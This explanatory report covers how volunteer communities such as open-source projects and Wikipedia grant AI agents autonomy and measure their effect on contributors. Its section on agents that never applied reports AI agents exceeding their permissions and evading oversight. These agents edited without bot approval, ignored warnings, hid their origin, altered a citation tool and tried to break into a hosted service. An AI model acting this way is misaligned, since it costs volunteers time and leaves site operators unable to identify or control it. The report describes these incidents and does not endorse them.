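# Measuring an AI agent's effect on human communities before granting it autonomy

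## How AI agents get permission to act in volunteer communities

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in a shared workspace, such as opening a code change or replying to a person, without a human writing each step. Agents now work in communities run by volunteers, mainly open-source software projects, whose code anyone may read and propose to change, and Wikipedia, whose articles anyone may edit. The people in charge of these communities have to decide how much autonomy to give an agent, meaning which actions it may take without a human approving each one first.

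An agent can do each of its tasks well and still leave a community worse off. Newcomers may stop coming back, the people who check its work may run out of time, or discussions may become less friendly. Measuring the agent's effect means finding out whether such things happen and whether the agent caused them. The community can then decide whether the evidence justifies giving the agent more autonomy.

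### The setting

An open-source project usually has a few maintainers, who can accept or reject changes, and a wider circle of occasional contributors. Many of these people are unpaid. Someone who wants to fix a bug edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and discuss. Reviewers ask questions or request revisions, and a maintainer then merges the change into the project or closes the pull request without merging it. Newcomers, people making their first contribution to the project, often first meet the community in this exchange.

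Projects can settle their own rules in the same way. In May 2026 contributors to Bitcoin Core, the project behind the most widely used Bitcoin software, debated a policy on AI contributions in a pull request, *doc: add an AI contribution policy* (2026). Four reviewers approved the text, four more had backed the idea, the approach or an earlier draft, and one opposed the idea.

AI agents write pull requests and review other people's. They also answer questions and sort bug reports.

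On Wikipedia, most edits go live as soon as the editor saves them, and other volunteers review them afterward and undo the bad ones. An agent with an ordinary account can therefore change what readers see on its first day, whereas in a software project it could only propose changes for review. This difference arises even if neither community has decided anything about agents, so it helps to place an agent's permissions on a single scale.

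### A ladder of permissions

| Rung | What the agent does | In a software project | On Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggest privately | Drafts something for one person, who may use it or not | Suggests code inside a contributor's editor | Suggests refinements to an editor's own draft |
| 2. Propose publicly | Posts a proposal that other people must take up or turn down | Opens a pull request | Suggests a change on an article's talk page |
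| 3. Act after approval | Carries out an action once a person has agreed to that action | Merges a change when a maintainer consents | Saves an edit that an editor has confirmed |
| 4. Act with later review | Acts at once, and people check afterward | Closes duplicate bug reports, which maintainers then audit | Edits live during a supervised trial |
| 5. Act alone | Acts with no routine check, and people step in if something goes wrong | Answers and closes questions unsupervised | Runs as an approved bot on its approved task |

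Each rung applies to a particular action, so one agent can be on several rungs at once. A project might let it merge routine updates subject to later review, but only let it draft replies to newcomers for a maintainer to review. The second rung also deserves more caution than it usually gets, because nobody approves a pull request before it appears, and somebody then has to read and answer it, even if the answer is no.

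The best-known scale for agents looks at the matter from the other end. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, define five levels by the role left to the agent's user:

- An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
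- A consultant gives feedback and direction while the agent takes the lead.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential step signed off.
- An observer can read the logs and pull an emergency switch, and nothing else.

They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can make a very capable agent ask permission before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job.

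The two scales line up loosely. Private suggestion suits a user who is an operator or collaborator, action after approval needs an approver, and an agent that acts alone makes everyone an observer. But in the essay, the user is whoever asked for the agent's services, and a maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger's agent didn't ask for it. That agent may operate at the highest of the five levels, with no input from its owner, and still be only on the second rung in the project that receives its work. The rung matters more to a community because it determines which members have to deal with the agent and when.

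### How Wikipedia approves bots

Bots have edited Wikipedia since 2002. English Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to get approval for each task a bot will perform. The Bot Approvals Group, whose members are technically experienced volunteers approved by the community, decides whether to grant it.

The operator starts with a public request that states exactly what the bot will do and links to any discussion in which editors agreed they want it done. Other editors and members of the group comment and ask questions. A member of the group then typically allows a short trial on live pages and sets its terms, though the group can skip the trial for simple and uncontroversial jobs. The operator reviews the bot's edits during the trial and repairs any damage. If problems appear, the group can extend the trial. It then approves or declines the task. After an approval, a bureaucrat (an editor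 who can change account rights) gives the account a "bot" flag, which hides its edits by default from the public feed of recent changes.

Any editor can ask for an approved bot to be re-examined, which can lead to new conditions or revocation. Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or outside the terms of its approval. The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving license, which does not entitle its holder to harm people.

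On the ladder, a bot goes from practice pages to the fourth rung during its trial and then to the fifth. The policy offsets this steep rise by keeping the work narrow. A bot should make no more than twenty edits a minute without explicit approval. Unsupervised bots should not make changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections. The exceptions are tasks for which the operator can show that no false alarms will occur, or for which the community has agreed to do without supervision, as it has for removing vandalism at an accepted error rate. Most of what people want from a language model, such as rewriting a paragraph or answering a question, depends on context.

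The group judges a bot request by the trial edits and any comments editors make about them. The bot must be harmless and useful, avoid straining the servers, do only work that has consensus, follow the site's other rules and explain its edits clearly. Some of the detailed rules protect people. Purely cosmetic edits are discouraged, partly because they fill watchlists with changes "not worth the time spent reviewing them". Operators must answer queries politely, and they should not use the bot's account to do it. Under this policy, the program edits and a human does the talking, so an agent that converses with newcomers does not fit it.

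Wikipedia editors noticed long ago that a trial reveals little about how people will receive a bot. On the talk page for bot requests for approval (*Archive 5*), one editor argued that a trial of 50 edits, or even of two days, tests only technical merit and doesn't affect enough people to give them a chance to complain. The complaints come after full approval, the editor wrote, "and thus the flamewars start". The proposed remedy was a probation of about a month, with a notice in every edit summary. The notice would have let more people object, but it would still have depended on their doing so, and newcomers who are put off and leave seldom file complaints.

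### AI note writers on X

X, formerly Twitter, lets its users judge AI writers by vote. In its Community Notes program, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who have tended to disagree find it helpful. In July 2025, X announced a pilot in which outside developers could submit AI note writers. An AI writer started in a test mode and had to earn admission before it could publish. X initially limited it to posts for which users had requested a note, labeled its notes as AI-written, and left the rating to humans. Later ratings could expand or reduce what it was allowed to write.

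This is the second rung, with a strict admission requirement. It provides broader evidence than a Wikipedia trial because many people with different outlooks rate the notes, and they continue to do so after admission. However, each rating concerns only one note, so an AI writer could score well on every note without the ratings showing that the volunteers who used to write notes were losing interest.

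### Schemes in which an agent earns its autonomy

Wikipedia and X each approve an agent for a specific task on a specific site. Other proposals seek a general method for giving an agent more autonomy as its record improves. These are mostly meant for companies, where the organization that owns the agent also bears the consequences of its actions.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts and tools, and the environment in which it works. The developer would give a working copy of the agent to an independent body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit evaluator, along with an "autonomy case", which is an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for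 changes. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, perhaps by a faster route if the change was small.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang sketch a test called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and counts as level five if it reaches a fixed success rate. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on down the levels until the agent succeeds. This finds the least help the agent needs, which is not quite the same as the help it is built to ask for. Yet the essay's own case for treating autonomy as a design decision depends on that distinction. The test also involves no one but the user, so a certifier could run it without learning how a reviewer on another project would respond to the agent's work.

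Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, take up the question of when an agent should move from one level to the next. They work at a company, Pheo, and their scheme assigns a tier to each skill separately. The agent first observes, then drafts in isolation, then produces drafts that a person must endorse before they have any outside effect, and finally acts by itself under monitoring. After the first step, which needs only a period of observation and a person's consent, promotion depends on a correction rate:

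ρ(W) = (outputs in window W that a human had to correct) / (all outputs in W)

To move up, the skill must have a correction rate that is below a set ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier. A window is a fixed number of consecutive outputs. If the organization has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs must also clear the scorer's threshold. A person must then record an authorization before the skill moves up. The skill is demoted automatically when corrections rise past a limit or when the requests become too unlike those the agent has handled before.

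Suppose the window is 50 outputs and the ceiling is 10 percent. If a skill needed 12 corrections three windows ago and needs 4 now, its correction rate has fallen from 24 to 8 percent, and it qualifies for a human decision. Read literally, the rule holds back an agent whose skill needed no corrections in either window, because its rate has not fallen. That is easy to fix. Weber and Taneja acknowledge a harder problem, which is that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped looking. They recommend monitoring the reviewers' engagement and planting occasional test cases.

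The evidence for the scheme is thin. A pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per arm used one language model to write answers and another to grade them on six qualities. The average grade rose from 0.717 with plain document retrieval to 0.957 once the system had material distilled from an expert's methods. It dropped to 0.930 when the topics shifted, and a change of technique brought it back to 0.957. The results have no confidence intervals, and the pilot did not test the promotion rule.

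*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from the cloud company Amazon Web Services, describes a more mechanical version. Every agent starts on probation with read-only access. A score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions, then determines which of four tiers it occupies. In the highest tier, it has full access and is only audited afterward. Accuracy makes up 25 percent of the score; safety, consistency and compliance make up 20 percent each, and efficiency makes up 15 percent. To move up, an agent must hold a score five points above the next tier's minimum for the entire 50-action window. It moves down immediately if its safety score drops below a separate minimum or if the system detects an attempt to hijack it with planted instructions.

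Human judgment affects the AWS score mainly through rejections. If operators reject 30 percent of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70, but with full marks on everything else it could still score 94 overall. It needs only 76 to leave the tier in which a human approves its riskier actions, so only the separate safety floor could keep it in that tier. The published scheme does not require a person to consent to a promotion, which is its biggest difference from Weber and Taneja's scheme.

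### Tests of the work, and the people around it

All these procedures collect evidence about what an agent produces. A Wikipedia trial produces edits, Community Notes produces rated notes, and the company schemes produce corrected drafts and logged actions. This suits their purpose, because broken edits and leaked passwords are real dangers that show up quickly. But an agent can pass all of them while the share of newcomers who return is falling, as it did for years on English Wikipedia after 2007. Detecting such a decline would require tracking community members, including those who never interacted with the agent's work.

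An output measure such as the correction rate can improve while an agent's effect on the community gets worse. A company's reviewer is paid to read drafts, and a manager can plant test cases, but a volunteer reviewer is free to give up. Maintainers who are tired of an agent's pull requests may approve them with little scrutiny, so the agent's correction rate falls just when its burden on the community is greatest. A rule that grants more autonomy for low correction rates would then reward the agent for exhausting the maintainers.

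On Wikipedia and X, members of the community that the agent will affect decide whether it can act, which is an advantage over the company schemes. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, the professional whom the agent serves authorizes it. Under the same rule, the operator of a coding agent could give it more autonomy because they were satisfied with its work, even though strangers had to review that work.

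### Agents that never applied

A procedure of this kind can control only agents whose operators come forward. In the first week of March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia articles on AI safety and forecasting and created several new ones. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognized the style and flagged it on March 6. The account then posted that it was an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's language model. One editor silenced it with a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features, and another blocked it.

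The episode lasted more than a week. When the editor who had blocked the agent asked what it had been for, it replied at length and named a person as its operator. A second attempt to silence it failed. The agent posted a complaint about an editor's conduct, and then lost the right to edit even its own talk page. It also published a blog post about the affair. It is unclear how much of this the agent did unprompted, because its operator said, according to Gizmodo, that he "might have suggested" writing about the experience.

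The Wikipedian judges that the agent caused far more trouble on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia. One of its articles was a competent summary. Judged only by its edits, the agent would have seemed a middling contributor, and the hours that volunteers spent on it would not have been counted. The bot rules had not caught it because it edited at a human pace and volume. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, which had disclosed nothing, ignored warnings and used home internet addresses to hide its origin.

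That same month the community tightened its rules on AI writing. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The old guideline barred only the use of language models to generate new articles from scratch. The new one also bars adding text they generate to existing articles. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the result and the model adds no content of its own. For article text, this returns language models to the first rung. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, had in mind both people and agents that use such models to create content, but the guideline doesn't make undisclosed agents easier to find.

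The largest known case came to light that autumn. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI acknowledged its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, searched its own sites and published a statement on October 5, which Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes at length. The foundation found edits by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Wikipedia requires approvals for bots, and the foundation wrote that "none of those approvals were sought in these incidents". Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, which are wiki practice areas, and none appeared on pages that general readers see.

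English Wikipedia's policy lets anyone run a few test edits in a sandbox without approval, so some of the agents' edits might have been routine and harmless if a person had announced them. A few more serious edits changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Wikimedia Foundation believes the aim may have been to fetch data from other sites through it. Agents also tried and failed to break into a note-taking tool the foundation hosts. They sent millions of automated requests, which "may have contributed" to a partial outage of a data service in May. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or that agents had coordinated through them.

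The attribution remains the foundation's belief. OpenAI did not respond to questions from The Record, which covered the findings in *Wikimedia Foundation* (Greig, 2026). The foundation complained about the effort needed to investigate and attribute the activity, and it asked AI companies to at least make their agents easy for site owners to identify.

Anyone who wants to measure an agent's effect needs to know which accounts belong to agents. A program that counts first-time editors would count the AI agent TomWikiAssist as a newcomer who made some contributions and did not come back.

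## How an agent could drive contributors away or help them stay

Even when every agent account is known, an evaluator still has to decide what to measure about the people. Project records can yield dozens of measures, and a few will get worse by chance after any change. It is safer to start from one permission, such as "the agent may open a pull request for any open issue" (an issue is a bug report or request on the project's public list), and to write down beforehand how it could lead someone to leave or stay. Each measure then tests a stated cause. Research from before AI agents is a good source of possible causes, because it records what put people off when nearly everyone they dealt with was human.

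### What stops newcomers

Steinmacher, Silva and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic literature review on the barriers faced by newcomers*, looked for studies of people trying to make a first code contribution to an open-source project. Of 333 candidate papers, 20 contained evidence of barriers. The team labeled each barrier, grouped similar labels and arrived at 15 barriers in five categories:

- Social interaction covers missing, late or rude replies and a lack of contact with established members.
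- Previous knowledge covers weak technical skills and unfamiliarity with the subject or with the project's habits.
- Finding a way to start means finding a suitable task or a mentor.
- Documentation can be outdated, unclear, missing or too long to search.
- Technical hurdles include setting up the software on one's own computer and understanding complex code.

Social barriers appear in 12 of the 20 studies, more than any other category. The findings about replies conflict. One study found that newcomers who got an answer within 48 hours were more likely to keep participating. Another, of the Mozilla and GNOME projects, found that a very rapid first response was associated with lower odds of becoming a long-term contributor, by 28 percent in Mozilla and 39 percent in GNOME. Its researchers interpreted these fast replies as a sign of low attention. In Hadoop, a data-processing project, newcomers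 who got no answer were no more likely to drop out than those who got one. Most of the studies used historical records, often from large and long-established projects, so the review is more useful for identifying possible causes than for measuring their strength.

*Social Barriers Faced by Newcomers Placing Their First Contribution* (Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues, 2015) combined the literature with feedback from nine students who had contributed to projects for a course, 24 answers to an open question sent to project mailing lists and forums, and interviews with 36 developers from 14 projects. The resulting model has 58 barriers, 13 of them social. Four concern the replies newcomers get, which may be missing, late, impolite or too advanced for a beginner to follow. Six concern the newcomers' own communication, including weak English and shyness about asking. The other three are difficulty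 finding a mentor, taking a blunt message as rude, and needing personal contact.

Trouble finding a mentor came up in all four sources and in seven projects. One newcomer who gave up on Hadoop said "some basic handholding would have helped". Only six of the 36 interviewees had given up, though, and the number of people who mention a barrier doesn't show how many it stops. Steinmacher and colleagues point out that some barriers act as filters, because earlier research linked them to better contributions later. An agent that removes a barrier may therefore bring in work that the barrier used to keep out.

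### Why established contributors leave

Miller, Widder and colleagues (2019), in *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?*, surveyed people who had stopped contributing after being very active on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source projects. Each had made at least 100 commits (saved sets of code changes) in each of three consecutive half-years and no more than five in the next. Of the 702 people invited, 151 gave valid answers, many with several reasons. The most common reason, given 37 times, was a new job that did not support open-source work. Other reasons included a change of role or project (25 times), lost interest (24) and a lack of support from peers (16).

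An agent could plausibly affect people's interest and the support they get, but no project controls who changes jobs, and those departures will continue with or without the agent. An evaluator can therefore learn little from a rise in one project's departures without something to compare it with. Miller and colleagues found that people who worked mostly nights and weekends, and so were more likely to be volunteers, most often gave social reasons for leaving, while those who kept office hours most often gave occupational ones. They caution that their groups are too small for firm statistical conclusions. If the difference is real, an agent's effects would fall mainly on the volunteers.

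The survey probably understates the reasons that matter most here. It reached only people who had stopped all public activity on GitHub, so it missed anyone who left one project in frustration and moved to another. It also selected people who stopped suddenly. Those who answered may have given a polite reason instead of the real one.

Some departures are no cause for concern. *How to Sustain a Scientific Open-Source Software Ecosystem* (2024) reports that many contributors who joined the astronomy software project Astropy because they needed the software stopped when their research moved on or the software had become good enough. An agent that fixed bugs quickly could get the software to that point sooner. Contributors who go quiet may also not have left. In *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021), a study of breaks taken by core developers, 13 percent of the developers cited a change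 of role, such as becoming a project manager or a mentor for newcomers. If an agent takes over routine coding, a maintainer who stops committing code may be spending the time on teaching.

Many projects would struggle to notice either kind of silence. For *Addressing OSS Community Managers' Challenges in Contributor Retention*, Feng, Kimura and colleagues (2025) interviewed six managers of open-source communities, checked their answers against research papers and blog posts, and surveyed 13 more people with management experience. They list ten problems, including a lack of tools for tracking retention (whether contributors stay), too little time for personal contact, and the difficulty of crediting work that produces no code, such as mentoring. Managers tracked retention using spreadsheets and mailing lists, and in some large projects they learned that a contributor had left only when something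 failed. One manager sends a friendly note to people who go quiet and says that nine times out of ten they respond. Evaluators could easily do the same, and they would learn people's reasons, which activity records don't contain.

### Six routes from a permission to a person

The barriers and reasons for leaving suggest five ways an agent could do harm and one way it could help. The delays below are estimated from how each would work, not measured.

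| Route | Prediction | Observable sign | Likely delay | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the starter tasks | Fewer people make a first contribution | The agent closes a growing share of the issues marked for beginners | Weeks for the tasks, months for the newcomers | Plenty of beginner issues stay unclaimed, or as many newcomers start on other work |
| The agent answers or rejects newcomers impersonally | Newcomers who hear first from the agent return less often than those who hear first from a person | They don't reply, and they make no second contribution | Days for replies, months for returns | Similar newcomers return equally often whoever answers them |
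| The agent's submissions use up reviewers' time | People wait longer and get less guidance, and some eventually leave | Human contributors wait longer for a first response from a person | Weeks for waiting times, a year or more for departures | Waits stay level as the agent submits more, or they began to grow before it arrived |
| The agent makes the code harder to read | Newcomers avoid the parts the agent has changed most, or fail there | First contributions shift to other files, and more attempts in those parts end unmerged | A year or more | The code gets no more complex, or newcomers do equally well throughout |
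| Maintainers respond with limits and closures | Fewer human newcomers get work accepted after a new rule | First accepted contributions drop when the rule starts | Months until there is a rule, then days | Newcomers get in at the old rate by another path, such as discussing an issue first |
| The agent helps with setup and questions | More people get from a first question to an accepted contribution | They get there faster, and fewer abandon the attempt | Weeks for first contributions, months for returns | No more people finish, or more finish once and no more come back |

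Each permission lets an agent affect contributors in only some of these ways. An agent allowed to open pull requests could take starter tasks, use up reviewers' time and complicate the code, and it might prompt new rules. For an agent allowed only to answer questions, the main things to watch are whether it discourages newcomers and whether it helps them, and it could do both.

### Starter tasks and first replies

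Communities have long expected newcomers to find their own work. In Freenet, a peer-to-peer network project covered by the 2014 review, members encouraged new participants to look for a suitable part of the software in 56.7 percent of cases, and both encouraged them and gave them a specific task in 16.7 percent. Some projects mark easy issues to help beginners choose. These issues are usually small and clearly described, so they are just as convenient for an agent.

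An agent can also work through a list of issues much faster than a volunteer can. Wasser (2026), in *When the Human Disappears*, describes an account, clearly an agent, that submitted dozens of pull requests within hours to a tool Wasser maintains. Nobody had yet checked whether the issues were viable, and Wasser banned the account. Some projects already reserve easy work for people. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, a study of AI policies in popular open-source projects, list two policy changes that bar AI from issues labeled as easy and as having instructions. Whether a project needs such a rule depends on its supply of beginner issues. If these usually sit unclaimed for months, an agent that does some of them doesn't take work from anyone, so the number of unclaimed issues should be recorded before the agent starts.

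The effect of an agent's replies is harder to guess. An agent will seldom be rude and can answer every newcomer within seconds, so a project's response times would improve at once. The Mozilla and GNOME result is a reason not to treat that as success. A newcomer may also learn from a first reply that an established member has noticed them. Seven studies in the 2014 review linked contact with members to success or staying, although the review found no clear evidence of which causes which.

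The wording of a message also matters, whether a person or an agent sends it. Steinmacher and colleagues cite a Wikipedia study in which changing the first warnings sent to new editors led them to contribute more. Evaluators should therefore test an agent that rejects newcomers' work with more than one wording before blaming automation itself for driving newcomers away.

Wasser mainly describes a discussion among 15 maintainers at the 2026 EuroPython conference. pyOpenSci, a group that supports scientific Python software, organized the discussion and expected complaints about review time, but the maintainers kept returning to the loss of human contact. One maintainer had told a contributor that some work looked AI-written, then learned that the contributor had written it themselves the night before. So agents can put off newcomers they never deal with, by making maintainers suspicious of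 everyone. A comparison between newcomers who met the agent and those who didn't would miss this effect, because both groups would face the suspicion.

Many projects already have rules on whether AI may write replies. Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues classified, 27.8 percent ban AI from communication such as comments and code reviews, and 13.9 percent permit it. Some of the projects with bans welcome AI-written code.

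### Reviewers' time and the code itself

*My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) describes how the number and size of pull requests became overwhelming over twelve months at Apache DataFusion, software for querying data that Lamb helps maintain. Some contributors submitted ten or more in a day. Contributors often answered review comments within minutes with what looked like unedited AI responses. Lamb learned little from these exchanges and doubts that the contributors did either. Longtime contributors now often wait weeks for a review, which Lamb attributes partly to a personal habit of starting too many things at once.

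*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) reports that organizers of events in other communities have also seen maintainers' time move from mentoring to reviewing, though it adds that systematic evidence from quantum software is still limited. It also describes how the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying for security reports in January 2026 after the share of valid reports fell from above 15 percent to below 5 percent. Curl's maintainer blamed both AI-generated reports and poorer human ones. For each valid report, reviewers had gone from reading fewer than seven reports to more than twenty, on average.

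Mentoring is also part of why some maintainers keep contributing. Maintainers at EuroPython described the joy of helping a contributor get a fix accepted. If reviewing agents' work replaces mentoring, newcomers lose that help first, and the maintainers may later leave too. They could leave long after a trial has ended, so waiting times and the amount of mentoring are worth tracking as early signs.

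These accounts describe a large volume of submissions from many senders. Some are autonomous agents, and many are people passing on an AI tool's output. A project that tests one agent can cap that agent's submissions. To measure how much the agent adds to reviewers' work, an evaluator has to count its pull requests separately from those of strangers. Otherwise, the general rise in submissions will be blamed on the agent or will hide the agent's own effect.

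Damage to the code would build up more slowly. One study in the 2014 review examined 450 projects on the hosting site SourceForge and found that projects with more complex code received fewer contributions from new developers. It is the review's only study of code complexity as a barrier, and it predates AI tools that can explain unfamiliar code. Newcomers with such tools may be able to work on code that was once too hard for them, so more complex code may no longer mean fewer newcomers.

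Agents may complicate code. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) recalls early AI-written fixes that hid deeper bugs in SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. Many agents still take the shortest path to making a test pass, without considering the library as a whole. A reviewer could reasonably accept each such patch and, after a few hundred, have code that nobody can follow.

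### Limits, closures and AI policies

Maintainers who feel overrun can restrict contributions, and in 2026 GitHub gave them several new ways to do it. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), published in February, describes a new option to limit pull requests to collaborators as a way to manage quality. Maintainers could also turn pull requests off. In June, GitHub added a cap on open pull requests from users without write access (permission to change the project directly), and then an option to stop those users from creating issues, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026). GitHub promises caps on open issues as well in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

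A cap on open pull requests is the mildest of these measures. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, a discussion at the mapping-software project GRASS, Karlovská (2026) thought a limit of two or three per person might improve quality. Choinière (2026) replied that they had already set the limit at 20 so as not to bother existing collaborators. Either limit would stop a flood from a single account without affecting a newcomer with one pull request. But closing pull requests to outsiders stops every newcomer who wants to send code directly, however good the code is.

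Maintainers complain about AI, but few policies ban it outright. Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, found AI policies in 245, and added the policies of 36 other well-known projects and organizations. Of these 281, 83.3 percent permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9 percent forbid it. Substantial human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, is required by 67.3 percent. Of the 92 files devoted solely to AI policy, maintainers created 84 in 2026 and have already revised about half.

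People are more likely to get hurt by the enforcement. The policies contain 188 countermeasures against poor AI work:

- 91 warn that maintainers will close pull requests, often with little or no review.
- 39 threaten to ban or block users.
- 26 bar fully autonomous agents.
- 9 restrict new or outside contributors.
- The other 23 include prior approval, labels, caps and refusing pull requests altogether.

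Few of these rules mention newcomers. The mypy project, which develops a type checker, closes pull requests from new contributors if AI wrote most of the work with little human input, and PocketBase, a database program, has temporarily shut out everyone except existing collaborators because of AI spam. But maintainers who close work because it looks AI-written are guessing, and the EuroPython story shows that they can guess wrong. A newcomer whose work is closed without comment faces one of the oldest barriers in the literature, getting no reply. Hora and colleagues say it is unclear how these measures affect legitimate contributors.

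Some exclusion involves no rule. Lamb used to put new contributors first and now plans to favor the software's actual users, past contributors, pull requests that others have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old. Lamb concedes that newcomers need a track record to get reviewed but can't build one without reviews. This change would be visible only in newcomers' longer waits, not in any policy file or setting. It might also shorten regular contributors' waits, so the average wait could stay flat while newcomers' prospects got worse.

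A few projects have gone further and now use their own agents for work that outsiders used to do. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or discussion, and that the drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside pull requests. The software company Vercel began using agents on its AI SDK, a toolkit that had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests by late June. Four weeks later, the company said, its agents were writing 25 to 35 percent of the pull requests it merged and closing 70 to 80 percent of issues. Fred Schott, who created the web framework Astro and then Flue, says Astro kept falling behind on issues for five years until agents put an end to it.

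These improvements help the people who use the software, but they don't show whether anyone new has joined. When an agent makes outside help unnecessary, the project also loses less by turning people away. If a project grants its agent more autonomy and restricts outsiders in the same month, a later drop in newcomers could come from either decision. It helps to record the date of every rule change and, where possible, to change one thing at a time. Even then, a drop in submissions doesn't show how many people wanted to send a pull request, because there is no record of the ones they could no longer open.

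De Icaza offered a small, tested bug fix to the game engine Godot and disclosed the use of AI. The project rejected the fix under its AI rules. It was one of roughly 60 to 80 improvements that de Icaza's team had made to its own copy of Godot. De Icaza says such teams now keep their patches to themselves, while contributors who don't disclose their AI use get theirs accepted. A strict policy may therefore reduce the number of declared AI contributions without reducing the actual number, which would make any measurement that relies on disclosure unreliable.

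### Help with getting started

De Icaza is nonetheless one of the maintainers who think AI has improved what people send them. De Icaza estimates that about 80 percent of SwiftTerm's pull requests now involve AI in some way. Users who once sent only a bug report now often send a detailed attempt at a fix, and over the past year those attempts have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. De Icaza runs two AI reviews before reading a patch and uses the results to coach the contributor or finish abandoned work.

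Lamb and de Icaza disagree less than their accounts suggest. De Icaza values pull requests because each comes from a user with a real problem, and actual users come first on Lamb's new list of priorities. De Icaza is also willing to pay for AI reviews, and acknowledges that a few overstretched maintainers of a large project would find it hard to review this way. Whether AI-assisted newcomers help a project may therefore depend on why they come and how much capacity the project has to review their work. A project can find out both before it expands an agent's permissions.

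An agent run by the project could help before a newcomer has any code to show, by explaining a failed installation, translating a question, or pointing to the right file. Someone too shy to ask a mailing list might ask an agent. FLOSScoach, a web portal that organizes information for newcomers, is a precedent. *Overcoming Social Barriers When Contributing to Open Source Software Projects* (Steinmacher, Gerosa and colleagues, 2019) describes how it can reduce some social barriers. Evidence for such tools in general is more limited. *Software Solutions for Newcomers’ Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024), a review, found that they were most often tested in laboratory experiments and that many barriers remained unaddressed. Such experiments can show that people finish a task more easily, but not that they return to a real project months later.

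The agent's help may also isolate newcomers from the project's members. The maintainers at EuroPython described contributors who felt so self-sufficient with an AI tool that they never spoke to the people running the project. A newcomer who gets every answer from the project's agent could make a first contribution sooner and still know nobody there. An evaluator should follow the people the agent helped until they have had time to contribute again, and record whether they ever exchanged a message with a human member.

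## Checking that a community health metric measures health

A trial that follows newcomers and reviewers needs health metrics to measure what happens to them. A health metric is a number computed from project records or surveys and used to judge a community's condition, such as the median time a newcomer waits for a first reply. An accurate number can still be misinterpreted, since an agent's instant replies would shorten that wait without anyone giving newcomers more attention.

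*Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026), a review of 49 works on measuring research software, distinguishes constructs, indicators and metrics. A construct is the abstract property someone cares about, such as a welcoming community. An indicator is an observable signal that people believe relates to the construct, such as quick replies. A metric is the fixed calculation that puts a value on the indicator. Construct validity is how well a metric measures what it is named for.

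### What "validated" means

People call a metric validated on very different grounds. For waiting time, a full validation would involve five checks:

- The definition is fixed. Someone has decided, for instance, whether an automatic greeting counts as a first reply.
- The computation is reliable, so two people who apply the definition to the same records get the same number.
- The metric agrees with other measures of the same thing. Where waits are short, newcomers should also say in a survey that somebody helped them.
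- It predicts later outcomes. If short waits are supposed to be an early sign of retention, newcomers who wait less should return more often.
- It responds to real change. When reviewers gain time for newcomers, waits should shorten by enough to show in the data.

Errors in computing a metric are more common than one might expect. *how much should you trust your oss data* mentions variables that changed in the middle of a year, records cut off partway, and datasets that would not join because only one was case-sensitive. Andrew Nesbitt, who supplies data to several efforts to score open-source projects, notes in *the mismeasure of open source* (2026) that curl's own credits name over 3,600 contributors, while GitHub's data service returns a few hundred because it counts only commit authors it can link to a GitHub account. Many scoring models also record missing data as zero, so a project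 that tracks its bugs on a mailing list appears to have no bug reports.

Agreement between measures can mislead too. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026) examined three metrics of cohesion, or how well the parts of a piece of code belong together. All three were variants of one formula, which can make it look as if separate measures agree. Similarly, agreement between the mean and median waiting times is little evidence that waiting time measures a community's health. A survey is a better check because its errors have different causes from those in waiting times.

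### Standard definitions

Community Health Analytics Open Source Software (CHAOSS), a Linux Foundation project, publishes definitions of community metrics, including response times, numbers of new contributors and newcomer retention. Two dashboards that follow the same CHAOSS definition of response time should at least compute the same thing.

A standard definition satisfies the first check and makes the second easier, but leaves the other three open. Malviya-Thakur and colleagues judge CHAOSS's metrics well defined, but find that their relationship to project survival, contributor retention and scientific reuse is still being established.

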